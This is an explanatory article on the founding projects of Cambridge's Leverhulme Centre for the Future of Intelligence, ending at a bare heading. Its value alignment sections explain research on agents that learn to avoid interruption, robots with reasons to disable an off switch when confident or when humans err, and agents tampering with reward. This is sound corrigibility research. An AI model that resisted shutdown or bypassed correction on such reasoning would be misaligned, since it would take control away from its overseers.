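# The Founding Research Programme of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

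## The 2016 launch, the list of projects and how the centre changed

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies the nature, ethics and effects of artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in October 2016 with a ten-year grant of £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. Its partner groups, which CFI calls spokes, were at the University of Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. In the early years, philosophers, computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers worked on about ten projects. Most of the projects centred on a concept whose meaning people disputed, such as intelligence, personhood, transparency or the alignment of an AI system's goals with human values.

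### From Puerto Rico to Cambridge

The idea for CFI came from another Cambridge institution, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had founded CSER in 2012 to study technological threats to human survival. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded the year before, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico that produced an open letter. Its thousands of signatories wanted research on "maximizing the societal benefit of AI" as well as on making AI more capable. CFI later quoted this line as the starting point of its project on responsible innovation. According to Article 36, a British group that works on weapons policy, the research priorities included autonomous weapons and how humans could keep meaningful control over them. The entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10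 million for research of this kind.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, developed the proposal for the new centre. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained that the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI would be at the centre's core. Its remit would be broader than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) and would include near-term problems such as autonomous weapons. He also wanted to help make the field one where talented people could expect lasting careers. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), CSER shared the credit for the proposal with CRASSH, Cambridge's centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities.

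The Leverhulme Trust had called for "bold, disruptive thinking", as Cambridge's Department of Engineering, in *The future of intelligence*, reported, and the university announced the grant on 3 December 2015. Price became director, with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of information engineering who works on machine learning, as his deputy. Three people led the spokes:

- Nick Bostrom, director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford
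- Murray Shanahan at Imperial
- Stuart Russell at Berkeley, where in 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)

Stephen Cave, a writer, philosopher and former diplomat, joined as executive director in July 2016, an appointment the university announced in *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration* (2016). Ó hÉigeartaigh expected about ten new postdoctoral posts and thought research positions would most likely begin in April 2017. Many of CFI's projects were therefore probably still at the planning stage, without staff, when it opened.

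The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the opening speech at the launch in Cambridge on 19 October 2016. The Long + Short printed the full speech in *Every aspect of our lives will be transformed* (2016). Hawking hoped that AI might help end disease and poverty and repair some of the damage industrialisation had done to nature. He also warned of autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, economic disruption and machines with a will that conflicts with ours. He said nobody yet knew whether powerful AI would be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. CFI now quotes him as adding at the launch that there is "huge value in getting it right", but those words appear in the press release of December 2015 and not in the printed speech.

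### Which projects CFI announced

Each account of the launch gave only part of the list. Business Insider, in *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility*, took six projects from CFI's new website:

- value alignment
- kinds of intelligence
- AI agents and persons
- science, value and the future of intelligence
- the regulation of autonomous weapons
- policy and responsible innovation

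The Long + Short, a magazine published by the innovation foundation Nesta, reported a total of seven projects over three years. It named four, of which only trust and transparency was missing from Business Insider's list. Adding that project to Business Insider's six gives seven, so these were very likely the seven projects on the website.

It is less clear whether the democracy project was part of the founding plan. On 18 October the University of Cambridge (2016) announced that the first research phase would include the implications of AI for democracy, alongside autonomous weapons, responsible innovation and transparent algorithms. Counting democracy brings the number of projects to eight. CFI may have settled on the project before adding it to the website, or the magazine may have left it out of its count. Since CFI dates the project leader's term from 2016, the project was probably in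 the founding plan even if the website didn't list it that week.

Price later counted "currently ten" projects, each with an academic leader, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an article for European philosophers of science. He did not list them all, but he mentioned democracy and the stories people tell about AI. Adding those two and a horizon-scanning project to the original seven gives ten. The horizon-scanning project is the least certain of these, because CFI called its head a "research exercise leader", and Price may have counted exercises separately from projects. If so, the tenth project might have been one of CFI's studies of augmented intelligence (human thinking extended by technology).

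AI narratives, the project on those stories, came after the launch, and none of the three accounts from October 2016 mentions it. The University of Cambridge, in *Dr Sarah Dillon to join Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, dated the project from 2017 to 2020 and named Dillon, a literary scholar, as its co-leader. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, traced the project in *AI narratives workshop findings* to questions that members of the public had raised during the society's work on machine learning. The project's four workshops ran from May 2017 to May 2018. CFI had thus taken on a question from a partner that was not among its founders.

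The best source on how the programme ended is CFI's *Completed Projects*, an archive that includes seven of the ten projects. It lists David Runciman, Anna Alexandrova and Stephen John as project leaders from 2016 to March 2020, but not which projects they led. Runciman is a political theorist and the other two are philosophers of science, and their project assignments in the table are inferred from those fields.

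| Project | Leader, where known | First evidence | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Teams at FHI and at CHAI, the latter under Russell | Business Insider, October 2016 | Completed |
| Kinds of intelligence | John Burden and Henry Shevlin, as later co-directors | Business Insider, October 2016 | Became a programme of the same name |
| Science, value and the future of intelligence | Probably Alexandrova and John | Business Insider, October 2016 | Completed |
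| Policy and responsible innovation | Probably Ó hÉigeartaigh | Business Insider, October 2016 | Completed; a later programme took up the subject |
| Autonomous weapons | – | Business Insider, October 2016 | Completed |
| Agents and persons | Probably Price, with Karina Vold as a research fellow | Business Insider, October 2016 | Completed |
| Trust and transparency | – | The Long + Short, October 2016 | Subject continued in the programme AI: Trust and Society |
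| Politics and democracy | Probably Runciman | University of Cambridge, October 2016 | Completed |
| Horizon-scanning and road-mapping | Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI | Leader's term, from 2016 | Completed; a later programme took up foresight |
| AI narratives | Dillon, as co-leader | University of Cambridge, for a 2017 start | Continued as Global AI Narratives |

The horizon-scanning project served the others. It was meant to map possible breakthroughs in AI and their social consequences, because the right methods of control would depend on how the systems worked and when they arrived. CFI's *Horizon scanning and road mapping* described two departures from the usual method. Researchers would look for the questions people disagreed on most and try to settle them with AI sceptics, and they would bring in historians, ecologists, economists and people from industry as well as engineers. Snyder-Beattie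 was FHI's director of research until 2019.

The project was under way by March 2017, when Armstrong (2017), in *AI*, asked Cave what he himself expected from the technology. Cave thought a public backlash against AI, like the one against genetically modified crops, was as big a risk as the technology itself and would deprive people of its benefits. He also worried that people would lose their skills, for instance if doctors came to rely on diagnostic software, and would lose any meaningful work as a result.

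### The claim to be first

The university introduced CFI as the first centre of its kind to examine "both risks and benefits, short and long term". Several organisations already studied part of this subject. FHI, founded in 2005, worked on a long-term question. In *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), the Oxford Martin School called it the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. CSER studied risks, of which AI was only one. Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh also led the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint Oxford–Cambridge venture that had recently won one of the FLI grants.

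FLI is harder to reconcile with the university's claim. Its stated mission since 2014 has been to steer transformative technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme risks, and its 2015 research priorities ranged from the general benefits of AI to weapons that armies might soon use. FLI's scope therefore covered all four parts of the claim before CFI opened. City AM noted in its launch coverage, *Stephen Hawking*, that DeepMind, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had also formed the Partnership on AI with similar goals.

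However, FLI was a think tank and a funder, and the Partnership was an industry body. The claim holds if "centre" means a university research centre devoted to AI with all four parts in its remit from the start. It is wrong as a claim about who first had the idea, and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not make it in 2015, when he wrote that CFI built on the "pioneering work of FHI, FLI and others". CFI added ten years of secure funding and a much larger role for the humanities.

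### From projects to programmes

The first projects ended roughly on schedule. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected researchers to start in April 2017. Three years from then would end in March 2020, the month when the terms of Runciman, Alexandrova and John ended.

By 2021 CFI had regrouped its research into larger programmes. The Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *Stephen Cave* described Cave as overseeing a team across five programmes. CFI's programmes have been Kinds of Intelligence, AI: Trust and Society, AI: Narratives and Justice, AI: Futures and Responsibility, and Philosophy and Ethics of AI. The first three match the three founding-era projects that are absent from the archive. The fourth combined several older subjects, and CFI's *AI: Futures and responsibility* includes strands on foresight, on governance and responsible innovation, and on safety. "Completed" in the table therefore means only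 that the original project closed, and work on its subject could continue.

On 21 November 2023 Cambridge placed CFI in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, whose researchers develop AI systems. CSER had proposed CFI eight years earlier. Cave became the institute's director. The University of Cambridge reported in *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* that CFI's master's course in AI ethics and society was entering its fourth year, and that CFI had just launched a second degree, an MPhil in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms.

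FHI, which closed on 16 April 2024, had been important to the founding programme. Its director of research ran horizon-scanning, and CFI's *Value alignment problem* lists FHI and CHAI as the two teams leading the value alignment project. CFI's *About the project* now lists only Imperial and Berkeley as spokes. CFI has not explained why Oxford dropped out, though FHI's closure is the obvious possible explanation. The closure did not end horizon-scanning, whose leader had finished in 2019.

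The leadership changed again in 2026. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, as CFI's executive director and a research professor. Cave remained CFI's academic director and became co-director of the institute. Price, the first director, now chairs CFI's strategy group. Varsity reported in *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role* that Shevlin, an associate director of CFI and co-director of Kinds of Intelligence, took a post as a philosopher at Google DeepMind from May 2026.

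CFI's long-term funding is an open question. Ten years from the launch ended in October 2026, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had written in 2015 that the founders would try to build longer-lasting funding on top of the Leverhulme grant. CFI has won other grants, but they pay for particular pieces of work and end with them. CFI's *Kinds of intelligence* includes a project on measuring AI capabilities that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded from 2021 to 2023. The IET's *AI undermining core human values* reports that the German foundation Stiftung Mercator gave the Cambridge team €2 million for research on AI and human values, as part of a package of nearly €4 million that included the University of Bonn.

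No public source names a successor to the core grant. CFI still describes the Leverhulme Trust as its funder. The University of Cambridge used almost the same description of the centre, without the reference to the trust, in *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a fundraising page online in September 2026 that sought support from philanthropic donors and companies. The university may have been preparing for the end of the grant, or the page's writer may only have seen no reason to mention an existing funder.

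## Value alignment, machine agency and personhood

The value alignment project studied how to give AI systems goals that lead to good outcomes for people. Agents and Persons examined what kind of thing such systems are and whether they would always be tools. Both questions arise with a machine that can rewrite its own software, because it may not keep the goals its designers gave it.

### What value alignment means

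CFI described the problem as one of giving AI systems "the right behavioural dispositions", meaning the goals or values needed for things to turn out well from a human point of view. Russell had named this the value alignment problem. The project looked for ways to stop AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values.

Alignment differs from obedience. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not stop in traffic because the toddler presses a red button. Alignment also differs from capability, since a very capable system can pursue a bad goal efficiently. Even a system with exactly the right goal can cause a disaster if it lacks a fact that the people around it know.

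### Agents that accept interruption

CFI named two lines of work at FHI. Both concern reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong imagined a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then an operator shuts the robot down and takes it indoors, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying to at most 0.5 a step, so the robot learns to stay inside, and the operator has unintentionally changed its task.

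Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Armstrong, of FHI, proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. They called an agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions do not stop it from learning to act as though nobody would interrupt it again.

Whether an agent meets this standard depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods. Each keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After every step, each method moves its estimate towards a target:

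- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the best action available in the next state
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), using the action the agent actually takes next

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. If an operator forces a poor action in s′, Q-learning still values that state by the best action there. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action, which lowers the value of the state, so the agent learns to avoid places where people interrupt it.

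Orseau and Armstrong proved the difference with a small example. An agent can stay in one state and earn a reward of 0.9 a step, or alternate between that state and another and earn 1 a step. But in the second state, an operator can force it to take an action that earns no reward. With γ at 0.5, alternating is worth 2 if nobody interrupts and at most 1.75 if the operator interrupts at least half the time. Staying put is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to stay put. A simple fix is to have Sarsa update its table after an interruption with an action drawn from its normal behaviour instead of the forced one.

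The proofs for these two methods assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. Interruptions therefore can't be certain from the start, although their probability can rise towards one. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine must resist shutdown. They left open whether every learning method could be made safely interruptible, including policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly.

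### Agents that pay to see their reward

The other FHI line of research dealt with the cost of human judgement. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), which dates from a 2016 workshop, studied an agent that sees its reward only when it pays a fixed fee. Rewards it doesn't see still count towards its total. In a clinical trial, for example, the reward is how well the patient does, and measuring this may require an expensive test.

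The simplest version has several options with unknown average payoffs. The best plan is to pay for observations at first, then stop for good, because information is worth less as the remaining time shrinks. It is hard to know when to stop because one more observation rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that considers only the next observation will value it at close to zero and stop too early. Krueger and colleagues' rule estimates how many observations it would take to change the agent's choice, and compares their total cost with the loss the agent expects if it commits now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it was more robust to different fees.

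In longer tasks, the agent should ask for information only where the answer could change what it does. For example, there is no point in asking what the starting position in chess is worth, because every game begins from it. Schulze and Evans continued work on the problem at Oxford in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018). *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) cites the original paper.

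This work can save human effort, but it assumes the human's answers are correct. Orseau and Armstrong likewise assumed that the designer had written the right reward function. That is a large assumption for value alignment, and the Berkeley group dropped it.

### The off-switch game

CHAI started in August 2016 with a grant of about $5.6 million from the Open Philanthropy Project. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described its aim as training machines to understand what people really want, instead of relying only on their initial programming. In its main model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot tries to maximise a reward it cannot see and must infer from a person's behaviour.

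*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to shutdown. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, a robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. The human knows how good the action is, while the robot has only probabilities for how good it is. The robot's payoff is whatever the human gains or loses.

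Suppose an action is worth +4 with probability 0.75 and −2 with probability 0.25.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless human | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | −0.4 | 2.3 |

A human who makes no mistakes allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring gains the robot 0.5 over acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring is strictly better than the alternatives if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way and the human always chooses correctly. The robot gains from leaving the switch alone because the human's decision gives it information about whether the action is good.

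Human error weakens this incentive. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 0.75 × 4(1 − e) − 0.25 × 2e = 3 − 3.5e. That exceeds 2.5 only when e is below 1/7, or about 14%. If the human errs more often than that, bypassing the switch is better by the robot's own estimate.

The robot's incentive to defer also weakens as it becomes more certain that its action is good. With the same payoffs and a probability p that the action is good, deferring is the better choice only if the human's error rate e is below (1 − p)/(1 + p). At 95% confidence, the human must make fewer than one mistake in 39 decisions. At full confidence, any chance of human error removes the reason to defer. A robot that keeps learning about human preferences will therefore have less and less reason to accept correction, which is dangerous if what it has learned is wrong.

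A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, and the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to defer is then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty raises the incentive, and a stronger expectation in either direction tends to lower it. Designers can't just make the robot doubt everything, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful. In simulations the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

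The model also assumes that the robot can get information only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. The game shows that a goal-directed machine need not resist shutdown, but it doesn't show how to build a machine that never resists.

CFI's *Stuart Russell* page lists the paper among his work. The paper's acknowledgements name CHAI and funders such as FLI and the US National Science Foundation, but not the Leverhulme Trust. CFI's project was probably in large part a shared heading for research its partners were already funding in other ways.

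### Beside the training of language models

Developers of language models in 2025 and 2026 mostly used other methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Developers also have AI systems grade answers against written principles, and they reward correct solutions in areas such as mathematics and programming. Jan Leike, one of the FHI researchers who worked on choosing when to observe rewards, helped develop the human-feedback method in 2017.

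This kind of training shares CHAI's premise that people can't fully write down what they want, so a machine has to learn it from their choices. But a language model doesn't normally keep an explicit set of probabilities about human preferences or calculate whether deferring would lead to a better outcome. If it accepts shutdown, it does so because training encouraged that behaviour, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will continue to.

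The difficulties carry over to models trained on human ratings better than the guarantee does. Raters who prefer confident or flattering answers will teach a model to produce them. The reinforcement learning step usually relies on policy-search methods, and Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether agents trained with those methods can be safely interrupted.

### The four strands of Agents and Persons

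CFI's *Agents and Persons* divided the project into four strands. One compared possible machine agents with familiar non-human agents, such as corporations and nations. Another asked whether AI systems would always be tools or whether some would be persons, with interests and rights of their own. CFI thought people might keep control of tools more easily, but that a machine built to be a moral agent could be a better guardian of human interests, along with its own.

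Researchers in the human personhood strand asked how AI would affect people's sense of themselves even if it remained a tool. The strand covered the future of work and the importance of agency to wellbeing. Price and Vold discussed a related worry in a 2018 article, *Living with AI*. According to CFI's *Huw Price*, they asked whether powerful AI would eventually have to police the human values it was meant to serve, and how to trade off safety and autonomy.

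The remaining strand, on goal stability, concerned whether anyone could reliably predict that an AI able to alter its own software would keep its basic goals. Without such stability, a solution to value alignment might not last. CFI connected this problem with the older philosophical question of whether agents can predict their own actions while still deciding.

### From goal stability to the decision theory workshops

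Price had been working on that connection before CFI opened. In May 2015 he and the philosopher Arif Ahmed organised a conference in Cambridge. CSER's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)* announced it as a joint event with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group in Berkeley. MIRI (2015) counted at least six talks on topics from its technical agenda. One was on "Vingean reflection", the problem of how an agent can trust a more capable successor whose exact actions it cannot foresee.

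The workshop series Decision Theory and the Future of AI followed in 2017. Price ran it with Yang Liu, a Cambridge philosopher at CFI, and Stephan Hartmann of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists meetings in Cambridge in 2017, Munich in 2018 and Canberra in 2019. Covid forced the organisers to cancel the next meeting, in Beijing. Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021), in *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"*, promised to return, but the series website lists no later workshop.

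The series covered much more than goal stability, and no talk on the 2017 programme was directly about that topic, although Ramana Kumar argued that finding the norms of rational choice is a different task from deciding which procedures to install in an AI. The resulting special issue of *Synthese*, *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* (2021), came closer to the original question. It includes a paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues on when a learning agent has reason to tamper with its own reward process, and on designs that remove that reason.

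### Can an agent predict its own choice?

Price spoke on the argument about self-prediction at the 2015 conference, and he and Liu presented their paper at another Cambridge workshop. The published programmes for 2017 and 2018 list no talk on the subject, but Alan Hájek, their main opponent, co-organised the Canberra meeting.

Some philosophers say that people can't predict their own choice while they are deliberating about it. On this view, a diner who is still deciding between red and white wine can't think it 70% likely that she will choose red.

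Liu and Price defended a version of this view in *Heart of DARCness* (2019). They began by pointing out that gaps in belief are ordinary. A satnav has no current route while it is recalculating, and a detective working through new evidence may have no settled view on whether a suspect is guilty. They argued that deciding is also a kind of updating, so a temporary gap is no cause for alarm.

Liu and Price took their main argument from the philosopher Richard Moran. A person who asks herself what she will do normally answers by considering what she has reason to do, not by studying herself as she would a stranger. Liu and Price imagined a hotel guest whose host asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. While he is deciding, the second question only repeats the first.

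Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replied that people often have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do. They know their past choices and may notice a slight inclination that nobody else can see. If someone is weighing two job offers and one university adds $10,000 to the salary, it is natural for her to think, while still deciding, that she is now more likely to accept that offer. Hájek also argued that if people could not assign probabilities to their own choices, they could not assign them to events that depend on those choices either. A man who is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry only if he picks Iraq, could not say how likely she is to worry.

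Liu and Price answered that the chooser's special knowledge comes from making the decision, not from observing herself. They accepted that gaps spread, as they do for the detective. They also conceded that the thesis fails if "credence" (degree of belief) covers an old estimate kept on file, or if "agent" covers a person together with a phone that predicts her orders. This leaves a plausible but narrow claim about people who are taking responsibility for a choice. Hájek's examples count against any broader claim.

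*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) compared such puzzles with the halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Similarly, an agent that always did the opposite of what it predicted could not correctly predict its own actions. This limit does not depend on any view of responsibility, so it applies more easily to software.

Neither argument shows that the goals of a self-improving AI would be unpredictable. Those who think deliberation crowds out prediction still accept that other people can predict what an agent will do, and that the agent can predict this itself when it is not deliberating. Engineers could try to forecast whether an AI would keep its goals, and so could the AI before it began to consider changing them.

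### The dispute over AI personhood

CFI had called the question of whether AIs are tools or persons a long-term issue, but legislatures have since taken it up. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined the opposite idea, "non-human corporations", in June 2026.

Lucius Caviola, a Cambridge social scientist who works within CFI according to AI Frontiers' *Lucius Caviola*, opposes the bans on AI personhood. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, counted 12 states where lawmakers had introduced such bills since 2022. The laws change little for now because AI systems have no legal rights. They mainly stop judges from recognising any later. Some newer bills also declare AI systems non-sentient, although scientists disagree about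 whether AI could be conscious.

The practical case for giving AI agents legal status is based on liability. If an autonomous agent causes harm, a court may find no person or company at fault. Alexander and Caviola suggested that an agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a court could deter it by threatening to take those resources away. The agent would not have to be conscious for this to work, just as a corporation does not have to be conscious to pay a fine. Alexander and Caviola did not think today's language models should have legal personhood. They also accepted that rights could help a rogue AI gather wealth or let one company create vast numbers of voters, and they preferred narrow bans, such as a ban on AI voting.

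Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, rejects legal personhood for any artefact. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, she argued that nobody can build an artefact that is a peer to humans. She wrote that something companies can manufacture and copy quickly would become "just a vector of power for capital" if the law gave it responsibility. She treated the large models that are harder to copy as corporate infrastructure, and added that corporations are not people either.

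They disagree most sharply over the comparison with corporations. Alexander and Caviola argue that corporations show legal status can be useful without consciousness. Bryson does not accept corporations as people, so the precedent does little to persuade her. Her worry about copying is also a serious problem for their proposal, because a company could let an agent take the blame, give up whatever money the agent held, and start another. Alexander and Caviola recognise that personhood could reduce human accountability, and they want any such law to keep companies responsible.

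Their warning that bans are hard to undo is less convincing, because a legislature can repeal a ban. Taking rights away from AI systems that already own property and hold contracts could be harder.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggested splitting personhood into separate rights and duties. Their precedent is maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize the funds of an AI agent that pays for its own servers and has outlived its owner, without giving the agent a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. This approach would meet much of the need that Alexander and Caviola identified. It would answer Bryson's objection only if courts limited it to agents that really had no owner, since companies would otherwise have a reason to make their agents look ownerless.

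## Intelligence, its measurement and trust in machine decisions

Decisions about an AI system's legal status, or about whether to rely on it, depend partly on what the system can do. CFI's Kinds of Intelligence project studied how to assess this. Its aim was "mapping the space of possible intelligences – biological, artificial, and hybrid", which CFI hoped would improve forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science lists Marta Halina as the project's director, with a team that included the psychologists Lucy Cheke and Alison Gopnik and the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo. The Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the work.

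### Why a single scale fails

Machines do not acquire abilities in the order that animals do. By 2019 AI programs had beaten top human players at Go and StarCraft II, but the learning programs of the time mostly could not search for an object that had gone out of sight, as chicks a few days old can. A program that is ahead of every human at one task and behind a chick at another has no single place on a scale of intelligence with worms near one end and people near the other. Averaging its scores over many tests would give it one, but that place would depend on which tests were included.

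### Finding a hidden reward

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. Psychologists often test for it by hiding a reward and watching where the subject looks. Success alone is weak evidence, because the subject can find the reward without keeping track of it.

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used several tests to tell tracking from shortcuts. They worked in Animal-AI, a simulated arena where an agent earns points by reaching coloured balls that stand in for food. There were three kinds of test:

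- **Cups:** The food drops into one of three walled areas. The agent must choose a ramp and can't climb back out.
- **Grid:** The food drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
- **Chick test:** The food rolls to one side and ends up behind a wall. In some versions, the lights go out while it is still midway between the two sides.

An agent that goes to where it last saw the food can pass the cup and grid tests, but it fails the chick test with the lights out because it last saw the food in the middle. An agent that always looks behind the biggest wall will pass many of the chick tests, but it fails the cup tests, where the walls are all the same size, and the grid tests, which have no walls. Control versions kept the food in view to check whether an agent could reach it at all.

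The team also wrote a simple program that approached visible food and steered round walls but had no memory. It passed just under half of the chick tests with hidden food, 11% of the cup tests and 4% of the grid tests. Anyone using only the chick tests might have credited it with an ability it lacked by design. The best learning agent passed 70% of the grid tests when the food was visible and 6% when it was hidden.

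Thirty children aged four to seven passed 74% of the tests they took, against 43% for the program without memory and 20% for the best learning agent. The children took only 51 of the 4,202 tests, although a larger share of those 51 involved hidden food than in the full set. Several learning agents did so badly even on basic tests that their failures are poor evidence about object permanence. One agent passed 80% of the basic tests after training only on basic tests, while another that had also trained on harder ones passed 9%.

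### The Animal-AI Olympics

Animal-AI began in 2019 with a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. *Challenge Accepted* (2019) explained that the entrants, like animals in a laboratory, would not know the exact tasks in advance. Sixty teams spent four months training agents in arenas they designed themselves. When they submitted an agent, they learned only how many of the hidden tests it had passed.

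*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) reported the results for 300 tasks, each in three versions, in 12 categories. The organisers' baseline was a hand-written program that steered towards the colours of food and away from the colours of danger. The table gives the percentage of tests passed; the mean and best scores cover only entries that beat the baseline overall.

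| Category | What the agent had to do | Baseline | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Reach food in simple settings | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-mazes | Choose between two visible options | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | Move away from food to get round a barrier | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Radial mazes | Remember which arms it had visited | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Spatial elimination | Work out where unseen food must be | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
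| Delayed gratification | Wait for a larger reward | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | Predict where food will fall | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence | Search for food that has gone out of sight | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Numerosity | Choose the larger amount | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Tool use | Move objects to get at food | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Generalisation | Cope with new colours and layouts | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
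| Internal models | Keep going when the lights go out | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

Some of these scores are weak evidence by themselves about the ability being tested. The baseline passed 41% of the numerosity tests without being able to count, so an entry with a similar score may not have counted either. Many agents did worse than the baseline on support and gravity because they failed to recognise food in the upper half of their view, probably having trained mostly with food on the ground. Their low scores may therefore not measure their ability to reason about gravity.

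The winner, Denys Makoviichuk's agent Trrrrr, received a small extra reward in training for moving upwards. This made it seek out ramps, which helped in some of the tests. Makoviichuk had guessed well about what the tests would contain, which is different from the agent having a general grasp of space.

### Agents against children

While the competition was still running, *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) put human performance on the tests at close to 100% and the best AI at about 40%. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) checked this with children. They turned 40 of the tasks, four from each of ten levels, into an online game. After removing incomplete results and players who did badly on the easiest level, they compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the AI entries.

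The children scored 0.605 on average and the AIs 0.341, out of a maximum of 1 that nobody could reach because points fell with time. But the children's average was also below the average pass mark, so "close to 100%" was too high for children playing at home. At least six children passed every task, so all the tasks were solvable.

Children and AIs did about equally well at reaching food in the open and choosing between visible rewards. The children were significantly better on the other eight levels, although both groups did poorly on tool use. The AIs also did much worse on a simple navigation task when the walls and floor had unusual colours, which suggests that they had learned to rely on colours that should not have mattered.

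The children had twice as long for each task, and those who often played games with a joystick tended to have a different pattern of scores. The children also had years of experience with solid objects, whereas the agents had experience only of their training arena. The comparison therefore shows which group could solve the tasks, but not which would learn more from the same experience.

It also shows what a total score hides. Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, scored 0.488 and 0.490 on the 40 tasks, which put both at the 22nd percentile of the children. By level they were far apart:

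| Level | ironbar | Trrrrr |
|---|---|---|
| Food retrieval | 97th percentile | 46th |
| Generalisation | 1st | 18th |
| Object permanence and working memory | 25th | 0th |

### From test scores to capabilities

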